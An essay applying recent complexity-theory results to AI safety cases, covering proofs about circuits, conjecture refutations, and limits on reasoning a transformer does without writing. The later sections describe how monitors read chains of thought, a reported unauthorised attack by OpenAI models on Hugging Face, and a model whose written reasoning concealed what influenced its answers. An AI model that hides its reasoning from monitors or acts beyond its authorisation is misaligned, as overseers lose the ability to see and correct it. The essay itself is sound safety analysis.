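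A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc and *permanent* ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, the permanent is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column, and the determinant is the same sum with minus signs on some of the products. A 30 × 30 matrix has about 2.7 × 10³² such products, but Gaussian elimination computes its determinant with about 9,000 multiplications and divisions, because the minus signs make many terms cancel. The best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is about a billion for n = 30.

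VP is the class of polynomials of moderate degree that polynomial-size algebraic circuits can compute, such as the determinant. The permanent is one of the hardest polynomials in a class called VNP. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the two classes differ. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains Anthropic's proof that the permanent needs algebraic circuits of size 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where the Ω again stands for an unspecified constant. OpenAI's proof gives the same kind of bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

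This grows faster than any polynomial, but only slightly. If the constant in Anthropic's bound were 1, the bound would exceed n³ only for matrices with more than 2²⁷ (about 134 million) rows. If the constant were 1/10, it would exceed n³ only for matrices with more than 2^27,000 rows.

Both proofs end with a diagonalization, after a step that Aaronson describes as a highly nontrivial kind of compression. Aaronson thinks they avoid the natural-proofs barrier because of the diagonalization. Fortnow adds that diagonalization handles only one of the two cases in Anthropic's proof, and that the other relies on the rank of a matrix.

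The result doesn't carry over to Boolean circuits. An algebraic circuit has to compute the right polynomial, whereas a Boolean circuit only has to give the right answer when the inputs are bits. For example, x² and x are different polynomials, but they agree when x is 0 or 1. Unlike an algebraic circuit, a Boolean circuit can also split a number into its digits, or compare two numbers and do something different depending on which is larger.

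Fortnow gives an example of how much weaker algebraic circuits might be. It's easy to decide whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, because you can put in random numbers and see whether the result is zero. The similar problem for Boolean circuits, deciding whether one ever outputs 1, is NP-complete even for circuits with only two layers. The Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be that circuits of polynomial size and depth of order (log n)² can't count the solutions of NP problems. This remains open.

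Real networks are not algebraic circuits either, because a ReLU compares its input with zero and every operation rounds its result. The theorem could apply to a network that only added and multiplied with perfect precision, but the unspecified constant would still prevent a developer from using it. The theorem also concerns computing permanents, which nobody has listed as a danger in a safety case.

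### Matrix multiplication has an explicit bound

A day after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI released a lower bound that gives a specific exponent for matrix multiplication. The usual way of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that about n^2.81 operations are enough, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI's internal model found an algorithm that lowered it to 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the algorithm. In November the model proved that no algorithm can achieve a smaller exponent.

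Maier (2026) outlines the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof assumes that a better algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network. These networks test whether all the words in a list are different, and each node handles at most three bits. A separate theorem limits how far such networks can be compressed, which gives a contradiction.

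The paper also gives a bound for every n ≥ 2. Any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions cost nothing. It holds over any field (roughly, any number system in which one can divide). The older bound in this table is Markus Bläser's, which is about 2.5n²:

| n | Entries in the result | Older bound | New bound | Usual method |
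|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65,536 | 164,000 | 131,072 | 16.8 million |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 41.9 million | 67.1 million | 68.7 billion |
| 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 10.7 billion | 34.4 billion | 281 trillion |

For matrices with fewer than 625 rows, the older bound is still better. Above that size, the newer bound gives a specific number of gates for each n, below which multiplication is impossible. A safety case would need a specific number like this, but OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers only the exponent, and the count for each n relies on the written paper.

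This bound can prove that a network is unable to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices exactly only if the network meets two conditions. It must be an arithmetic circuit, with no ReLUs or rounding, and it must perform fewer than 67.1 million multiplications in which both factors depend on the input. A single attention layer with GPT-3's dimensions performs about 200 billion of these when it reads 4,096 tokens, which is about 3,000 times the limit.

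No such bound has been proved for Boolean circuits. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch writes that "the good money" is on the bound holding there too, but on nobody proving it for a long time. After the autumn's results, though, he advises waiting 35 days.

### A superlinear bound for ordinary circuits

The matrix multiplication paper also contains a second result, which does concern Boolean circuits. *Element distinctness* is the task of deciding whether all the words in a list are different. To reach its contradiction, OpenAI's model proved that this task needs more than a constant number of gates per input bit.

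OpenAI did not point this out. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the paper, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a *New Scientist* article of 4 December. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated", but was confident that the bound is correct.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) has an exact statement. The list has 2^w words with 2w bits each, so the input has n = 2w·2^w bits. The gates read two bits each and can compute any function of them. For some η > 0 and all sufficiently large w, a circuit for the task needs more than

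(n·w^η − 3n)/4

gates. Since w is close to log₂ n, this grows like n(log n)^η. The previous record for this kind of circuit was Li and Yang's 3.1n, and the new bound is the first for an explicit function to grow faster than any constant times n.

It is also the most relevant of the November results for neural networks. It holds for circuits of any depth, and we can build a threshold gate or a ReLU out of two-input gates. A developer would still get nothing from it for a particular model, because the proof shows only that η exists, without giving a value. How large the list has to be before this formula exceeds 3.1n depends heavily on η:

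- If η were 1, w would have to be at least 16. The list would have 65,536 words of 32 bits.
- If η were 1/2, w would have to be at least 238, and the list would have about 4 × 10⁷¹ words.
- If η were 1/10, w would have to be about 750 billion.

Even a much better proof would not change this enough to matter. A circuit can sort the list and compare neighbouring words using a number of gates proportional to n log n, so no one can prove a bound that grows faster than that. For 65,536 words of 32 bits, n log₂ n is about 44 million, and a model with 27 billion weights does more arithmetic than that for every token.

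### Fortnow and Aaronson on P ≠ NP

These results have divided theorists over how soon to expect a proof that P ≠ NP. Fortnow wrote on 3 December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because we don't understand what computation can do. He gives the example of neural networks, saying that nobody really knows why they work as well as they do, yet a proof would have to show that no choice of weights makes them solve the clique problem.

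Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote a week earlier that he now feels for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". He was most impressed that OpenAI's model could prove any exponent above 2 for matrix multiplication, because he had never expected this to be much easier than P ≠ NP. He is much surer that P ≠ NP is true than of when a proof might come. His confidence that it is true was 97%, fell to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and rose to 96% with VP ≠ VNP.

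They mostly agree about what the theorems establish but differ on whether a run of surprising proofs about algebraic circuits is evidence about Boolean ones. Fortnow thinks that VP ≠ VNP provides no technique for dealing with the full power of ordinary computation. In a comment on his December post, a reader, Patrick, objects that AI systems may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would need to be confident that people couldn't solve the problem in centuries. That seems a fair objection to Fortnow's "in my lifetime", but a weaker one to his claim that current methods are inadequate.

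Both wrote before *New Scientist* reported the element distinctness bound. That bound is better evidence for Aaronson's view than the algebraic results are, because it concerns Boolean circuits. Zamir suggested, as an illustration, that a 1% chance the day before might now be 5%. The bound is still very far from proving P ≠ NP, since it can't exceed the order of n log n and a proof would have to rule out every polynomial running time.

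If Aaronson turned out to be right, it would make only a limited difference to a safety case. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, neural networks and programs that test satisfiability could still do well on the cases that matter in practice. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore not show that a model fails to find flaws in real software.

A proof that P ≠ NP also wouldn't rule out every set of weights, because P ≠ NP is about single algorithms that work for inputs of every length. It would rule out only families of networks that some efficient procedure can construct. Ruling out arbitrary weights, chosen separately for each input length, requires proving the stronger statement that some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits.

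A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would be closer to what a developer needs. Under the usual assumptions about precision, it would show that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow arbitrarily long lists of cup shuffles in one forward pass. To apply it to a 32-layer model, the developer would still have to know whether the model starts to fail at a thousand shuffles or only beyond the longest prompt it accepts.

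## Checking what a proof assumes

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, so theorists usually assume that they do. A proof that depends on an unproven conjecture like this one is called *conditional*. Summaries often omit the condition. For example, the abstract of *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* describes following a chain of links as a task that "cannot be solved without Chain-of-Thought", but the theorem adds "under standard complexity-theoretic assumptions". The main assumption is that TC0 and NC1 differ.

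### From circuits to cups to chains

Such proofs rely on *reductions*. A reduction translates one problem into another, so that any method for the second also solves the first. Here is how to get from an arbitrary problem in NC1 to following links:

1. Barrington showed how to turn any NC1 circuit into a list of shuffles of five cups, where each shuffle depends on one input bit. To get an AND of two conditions, do shuffle A if the first holds and shuffle B if the second holds, then undo A and undo B under the same conditions. If either condition fails, everything cancels. If both hold, the cups end up in a new order, as long as A and B give different results when done in the opposite order.
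2. Each layer of the circuit makes the list at most four times longer. A circuit of depth log₂ n therefore gives at most n² shuffles.
3. Turn the shuffles into links. If the first shuffle moves a cup from position 2 to position 5, write "position 2 at time 0 leads to position 5 at time 1". A thousand shuffles give 5,000 links, and finding out where one cup ends up means following 1,000 of them.
4. Suppose a transformer with a fixed number of layers could follow chains of any length in one forward pass. The transformer is in TC0, and so is the translation, which only looks up bits and relabels them. Every problem in NC1 would then be in TC0.

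So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer exists. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* uses a version with two chains and concludes that, for any fixed depth, there is a chain length at which every setting of the weights has an error rate of at least some c. The theorem gives no value for the length or c. One wrong answer among all the prompts of that length would satisfy it.

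If the conjecture were false, some fixed-depth transformers could track the cups through any number of shuffles, provided their precision and vector size can grow with the length of the prompt.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists had relied on one such premise for 27 years before it was disproved in October 2026. The premise concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list, such as "x or not y or z", is true. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best known algorithm in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰.

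Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that the base of this exponential can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. The strong version (SETH) is that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT (where clauses have up to k variables) in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so an algorithm that refutes ETH also refutes SETH.

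In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Lance Fortnow listed SETH among several strong assumptions of which "we can't be completely confident", but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

An internal Claude model found the core of a refutation on 16 October 2026, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI announced its own on 26 October. Both companies had their proofs checked by computer. OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for any fixed k, and even counts the solutions, in about

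2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent is n times a factor that shrinks towards zero, so no c > 0 works for all n. The factor shrinks very slowly, though.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of the method with a small example. The clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃" have five solutions in common. The solutions to each clause can't be counted separately, because both clauses contain x₂. The method therefore replaces x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. It scores each clause 1 if true and 0 if false, extends the scores to fractions by arithmetic, multiplies the two scores, and adds up the products over all eight settings. The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the clauses no longer share a variable, so the total is 3 × 1. This value and the slope at T = 1 give the total at T = 0, which is 5. In a large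 formula, the hard part is cutting enough connections while keeping the slopes quick to compute.

Simpler proofs appeared within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports another a month later.

### What happened to the bounds on attention

Attention compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Developers would like a faster method, but several theorems limit how much faster it can be. Their proofs start from the *orthogonal vectors* problem, which is to decide, given two lists of n bit strings, whether some string in the first list and some string in the second never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps, for any ε > 0, even if the strings are only a constant times log n bits long.

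SETH implies this conjecture. We can split the n variables of a formula into two halves and make a list for each half. For each setting of that half's variables, the list has a string with a 1 for every clause the setting doesn't make true by itself. If a string from one list and a string from the other have no 1 in the same position, their two settings together solve the formula. With 40 variables, each list has about a million strings. An algorithm that takes N^1.9 steps on lists of length N = 2^(n/2) would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95n) steps, whatever the length of the clauses, contradicting SETH.

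Josh Alman and Zhao Song assumed SETH itself when they proved a bound for attention in 2023. They considered heads whose vectors have on the order of log n entries. If the entries' magnitudes stay well below √log n, an algorithm can approximate the output in nearly linear time. Once the magnitudes reach that size, no algorithm can do this in n^(2−ε) steps if SETH holds.

As written, the second half of their theorem now tells us nothing, because its premise is false. That doesn't make its conclusion false, and we can recover a version of it from the orthogonal vectors conjecture alone:

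1. Make a token for each string. Let the score between a string in the first list and one in the second be −4 ln n times the number of places where both have a 1.
2. A pair with no common 1 has score 0, so it counts e⁰ = 1 in the weighted average. Any other pair counts at most 1/n⁴.
3. Add one more token that always counts 1/n². Give it the value 0, and give every string in the second list the value 1.
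4. For a string with an orthogonal partner, the head's output is close to 1. For a string without one, it is close to 0. With n = 1,000, the outputs are at least 0.999999 and at most 0.001.

Anyone who could approximate these outputs in n^1.9 steps could therefore solve orthogonal vectors in about the same time. This argument doesn't restore Alman and Song's exact threshold, because its scores can reach the order of (log n)² and theirs needed only log n.

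Alman and Hantao Yu showed in 2024 that models with a running time well below n², where n is the input length, can't do certain comparisons of documents that transformers can. For one of these tasks, finding the least similar pair in a collection, the proof only needs to assume the orthogonal vectors conjecture. That conjecture is about how long it takes to find two strings of bits that have no 1 in the same place. If each place stands for a word, two such strings are two documents with no word in common. The result applies to a whole range of faster architectures, and it still stood after October.

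*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that the conjecture the proof now relies on is still open, and that the new k-SAT algorithms are not known to give a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors. The paper also proves a form of the conjecture, without any assumption, for AC0 circuits and slightly longer strings. Those circuits have no threshold gates, so the result doesn't cover attention.

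But the conjecture has lost much of its support. Besides deriving it from SETH, theorists had derived a version for longer strings from the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which is about finding groups of items in which every three (or every four, and so on) are linked. Fischer (2026) refuted that hypothesis as well, in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*. Fischer's algorithm finds groups of four in n^3.99999 steps instead of n⁴. An older premise, a version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length, is still open, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The translation above works for such clauses if the strings may be longer. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a new assumption for the same purpose, but researchers have had very little time to test it.

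### The new algorithm is useless at real sizes

None of this made any actual 3-SAT problem easier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the faster of its two algorithms tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proven running time drops below 2ⁿ only when the total number of variables and clauses exceeds 2 to the power of a billion. For Anthropic's algorithm, Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that the company's analysis puts the crossover above 10^10,000 variables.

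These comparisons also favor the new algorithm, because trying every setting was never the best alternative. Even if the hidden constant in OpenAI's bound were 1, the bound would not beat 1.307ⁿ until about 10⁷⁹ variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that the new algorithm "will never beat" CDCL, the method used by programs that solve 3-SAT in practice.

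So a theorem's premise can turn out to be false while the task stays exactly as hard for any real computer. And even if ETH is true, it doesn't imply that any particular formula is hard. If c were 0.001, ETH would require only two steps for a formula with 1,000 variables.

### Replacing a failed premise

Many results still hold in a weaker form under a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues revisit a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, and prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis. A typical bound that used to rule out 2^(o(n)) steps, meaning any exponent that grows more slowly than n, now rules out only exponents of n^(1−ε). Some finer distinctions are lost because the weaker hypothesis can't rule out logarithmic improvements in the exponent.

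Falling back each time on a hypothesis that has not yet been refuted is risky. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), which relies on the same weaker hypothesis, says that theorists disagree about whether it is reasonable. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests that one could now conjecture that no algorithm for 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) is faster than n^1.5, at least until an AI finds one with exponent 1.499999.

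### What a reviewer should ask for

Someone who reviews a safety case should want every conjecture behind a theorem listed, including those inside the results it cites. The author should name the weakest conjecture that is enough for the proof, which may be weaker than the one in the paper. The author should also say what would follow if it were false, because the answers differ a lot:

| Claim | Premise | Status in December 2026 | If the premise is false |
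|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed-depth transformer can track cups through any number of shuffles | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open | The claim is false, if precision and vectors may grow with the prompt |
| Nobody can approximate attention in n^(2−ε) steps (Alman and Song) | SETH | Refuted | The claim is open, and a version follows from the orthogonal vectors conjecture |
| No model that runs in n^(2−ε) steps can find the least similar documents (Alman and Yu) | Orthogonal vectors conjecture | Open | A faster algorithm can detect documents with no common word, so the claim loses its support |
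| One attention layer with GPT-3's heads fails at some two-step look-ups among 14,350 elements (Peng and colleagues) | None | Proved | Not applicable |

Only the last claim has a number that a reviewer can compare with a real prompt. A reviewer should prefer a modest bound like this one to a sweeping one that depends on a conjecture.

The status column can now change within the lifetime of a single model. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two more standard hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995 rather than the expected 2 and 3. Gasarch credits the algorithms to Anthropic. Fischer's result came from a long chat with a GPT-6 model, and Claude Opus 5.5 then refined the result, with very little human input in either case.

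AI has also helped with proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another of the assumptions Fortnow listed in 2016, and Chukhin used AI tools heavily for the unconditional circuit bounds. But the main risk to a safety case is that one of its assumptions will be refuted. Refuting a conjecture that a task is hard requires finding only one good algorithm, whereas proving it requires ruling out every such algorithm.

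The main evidence for most of these conjectures was that many people had tried to refute them and failed. Gasarch gave this as a reason for believing in ETH two years before it was refuted, while noting that it isn't mathematical evidence. Such failures are weaker evidence now that a model can succeed where people failed for decades. A developer could get better evidence by having the strongest available models try to refute a premise before relying on it. If the models failed, that would be some evidence for the premise, though perhaps not much. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so a conjecture can survive such an attempt because the model wasn't good enough yet.

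## Models that write out their reasoning or use tools

The bound by Peng and colleagues does not depend on any conjecture, but a model can get around it by writing a single word. If asked for the profession of John's mother, the model can first write her name, "Helen", and then only has to look up Helen's profession in the next forward pass. The theorems about attention and TC0 apply to a single pass, whereas a deployed model runs thousands of passes and can read back everything it has written. Gemma 3 27B can do up to 11,662 steps per pass, so it could do up to 11.7 million steps in sequence while writing a thousand tokens.

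### How written tokens serve as memory

A *Turing machine* is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells with one symbol each, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Given the symbol under the head and the machine's current state, a rule determines what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. Turing machines can run any algorithm, though often slowly.

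A transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the symbol written, the move and the new state. To choose the next token, the network does the following:

1. One attention head averages all the moves so far, counting left as −1 and right as +1. Together with the number of steps, this average determines where the machine's head is now.
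2. Another attention head finds the most recent token that wrote to this cell. If there isn't one, it reads the original symbol from the prompt.
3. The feedforward network looks up the rule for this symbol and state. The list of rules is finite, so it fits in the weights.
4. The model writes the result as a new token.

For example, this machine adds 1 twice to the binary number 01, starting at the right-hand digit:

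| Step | Position | Symbol there | Where the network finds it | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | The prompt | Write 0, move left, carry the 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | The prompt | Write 1, move right, start the second addition |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | The token from step 1 | Write 1, stop |

Before step 3, the moves average to zero, so the head is back where it started. The prompt still has a 1 in that position, but the token from step 1 is more recent. The tape ends up as 11, which is 3 in binary.

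William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing a number of tokens proportional to t. In their construction, the precision of the transformer's arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the text's length, because the network has to distinguish all the positions.

### What a larger budget of steps allows

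Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, build on this result and its converse, which is that a Turing machine can imitate r written steps on a prompt of length n in roughly r² + n² steps. The square comes from attention, since every new token reads all the earlier ones. Together with older results, this gives the following picture for a fixed number of layers:

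| Written steps on a prompt of length n | What some setting of the weights can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything a Turing machine can solve in about n steps, and nothing that takes it much more than n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve |

The first row holds because so few texts are possible. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only n texts of length log₂ n. A threshold circuit can check in parallel whether the network would have written every token in each text. It then uses the answer from the text that passes. For any fixed vocabulary, this circuit has constant depth and polynomial size, but the polynomial can be extremely large. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 17 written steps, the circuit has to check about 10⁸⁰ texts.

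A model in the second row can already track five cups through any number of shuffles by writing down their order after each one. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this task in one pass.

Le and colleagues proved in November 2026 that extra steps continue to help beyond this point. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n steps, and any ε > 0, transformers can solve strictly more problems with r(n)^(1+ε) steps than with r(n). The proof assumes no conjecture. Here is how it rules out that n² steps are no better than n:

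1. Take any problem that a transformer can solve in m³ steps on prompts of length m.
2. Pad each prompt with meaningless symbols until it is about m^1.5 long. The same m³ steps are now only the square of the prompt's length.
3. By assumption, another transformer can solve the padded problem in about m^1.5 steps.
4. A third transformer can take the original prompt, write the padding itself, and continue like the second one. That takes about m^1.5 steps, which is less than m². So n³ steps are no better than n².
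5. Repeating the argument shows that n⁵ and then n⁹ steps are no better than n. But a Turing machine can imitate n written steps in fewer than n³ steps of its own. By a theorem from 1965, Turing machines can solve more problems in n⁹ steps than in n³, and a transformer can imitate them with n⁹ written steps. This is a contradiction.

This is a proof of form A for models that write, as long as they have a limited number of steps. However, it shows only that some hard problem exists. That problem is constructed by diagonalization, so it need not resemble anything a developer worries about. The budgets are also stated only up to constant factors. For a prompt of 131,072 tokens, n^1.01 is only 12% more than n, a difference that a constant factor could easily outweigh. For budgets of fewer than n steps, the question is open.

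### Tools, stored text and many copies

A model with a code interpreter can get the result of a long computation without writing out each step itself. For example, it can write a short program with a loop that runs a billion times and read the output. The network's depth doesn't limit how many steps such a program can run.

Saving text in files or elsewhere lets a model work past the limit on the length of its prompt. When it reaches that limit, it can save a summary and continue from there, or another copy can take over. Copies can also search in parallel. For example, a thousand copies can each look for flaws in a different program, and only one has to succeed.

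If a system can write out its reasoning or use tools, a developer therefore can't use the fact that transformers are in TC0 to argue that the system is unable to do something. Form A of the flaw-finding claim fails for such systems, except in the sense that no computer can find every flaw, because some setting of the weights makes the network run an existing flaw-finding program step by step. Training may never produce those weights, but a proof about the whole architecture has to cover them.

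The remaining limits apply to every computer, so they give little reason to think that a particular model is safe. An AI system can't decide the halting problem, and it can't finish a computation that needs more operations than its hardware performs.

### Why a limit on unwritten reasoning would be useful

The hidden-reasoning claim still holds because it is about what a model can do between written tokens. If long plans have to pass through text, someone can read them.

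Sheffield and colleagues give examples of harmful projects that seem to need a lot of sequential reasoning, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company that built it. A model could consider many strategies in parallel, but at some point it would have to pick one, find problems with it and revise it. A limit on unwritten reasoning could also support an inability argument about scheming, like the one Google DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because stealth is harder for a model that has to plan in writing.

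Written reasoning has already helped explain an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

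### Computing the opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which counts the steps between one piece of readable text and the next. The published figures are upper bounds, which are useful to a developer because the true depth cannot be higher.

To get a bound, start at each readable output and trace the computation back to the previous readable text, adding up the steps. Applying a function to a single number takes one step, and adding up k numbers takes log₂ k steps, rounded up. For the toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons, the total of 9 breaks down like this:

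- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply the ReLU.
- The second hidden layer takes 4 steps: one to multiply, two to add four numbers, and one for the ReLU.
- The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add.

In a transformer, the computation at each token can also use vectors computed at earlier tokens, which are never written out as text. The longest path through these vectors doesn't grow with the number of tokens, because each layer can use only the earlier tokens' vectors from the layer below. Unwritten information therefore moves up one layer at each step, so the number of layers limits the path's length, however long the text is.

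Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and also wrote a program that gets them from a model's code in seconds. The program misses some shortcuts, so its bounds are about 28% higher.

| Model | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

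The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Sheffield and colleagues get a depth bound of just 1,954 for the smallest model, because their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so a single gate can do several of the operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count separately. Since the absolute numbers depend on the choice of gates, comparisons between models are more meaningful. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their architectures secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

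For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, their approximate formula is

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. GPT-3 has 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, so this gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. Doubling the size of the vectors would add only 384 steps, while doubling the number of layers would double the total.

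No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure. If training compute keeps growing fivefold per year and developers keep dividing it between width and depth as they do now, depth should grow by about 22% per year.

### Ten thousand steps is a lot

These bounds still allow a lot of computation that a model doesn't write out. A known design can sort 1,024 numbers in 55 steps using the gates that Sheffield and colleagues allow. A depth of 1,954 is enough to do this 35 times in a row. Gemma 3 1B probably can't do anything like this in one pass, because its layers are much less flexible than an arbitrary circuit, but the depth bound doesn't rule it out.

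Many tasks that look sequential have parallel shortcuts. A person would follow a chain of 1,000 links one at a time. A parallel method can extend every link at the same time, so that each one goes two steps ahead, then four, then eight. After ten rounds, each link goes 1,024 steps ahead. Masking can interfere with this method in language models, because a token can't use links that come later in the prompt.

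The cup shuffles have a shortcut that works even with masking. In the first round, each token combines its own shuffle with the one before it. In the next round, it combines this result with the result from two places back, then four, and so on. The number of rounds grows without limit as the number of shuffles increases, which the conjecture requires, but 17 rounds are enough for 131,072 shuffles, and even Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. So a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ might not rule out a real model tracking the shuffles in any prompt it accepts.

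Ruling out hidden planning would require a stronger conjecture, that some problems in P have no parallel method with a depth anywhere near log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention one candidate, planning a series of actions with partly random outcomes. Most theorists believe this conjecture, but it doesn't give the depth required for a planning problem of a particular size. A developer who has proved that a model's depth is at most 11,662 therefore has no required depth to compare it with.

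### What models can do without writing

Experiments can partly fill this gap. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is based on 31 benchmarks that need only a single forward pass and 6 where the model generates a longer answer. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Astra's performance was much higher on tasks that require sequential reasoning, including puzzles and multi-step look-ups.

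*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions where each fact leads to the next. Among selected problems that Sol did badly on, Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The examples were chosen to be instructive, so they show that Astra has improved but not how often it succeeds.

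It is less clear why Astra's maths score rises when the prompt includes the numbers from 1 to 500. The extra tokens give each layer more vectors to work with in parallel, without making the network deeper. That may explain the higher score, but the model might also be responding to the unusual prompt in some other way.

Two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, looked at the opposite case. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, both gave models tasks they could do well only with written reasoning, and tested whether they could still do them without a monitor noticing. The models struggled, which is good evidence for the hidden-reasoning claim, but only for tasks that still require writing, and Astra can do more without writing than earlier models could.

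### Written text may not contain the reasoning

A monitor may learn little from a model's reasoning even when the model writes a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done. The monitor did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length. An exception was a set of health questions to which the researchers added the patient's opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's written reasoning justified them in a way that looked independent of the opinion.

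Astra can also control its chain of thought much better than earlier models. OpenAI instructed it, for example, to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%.

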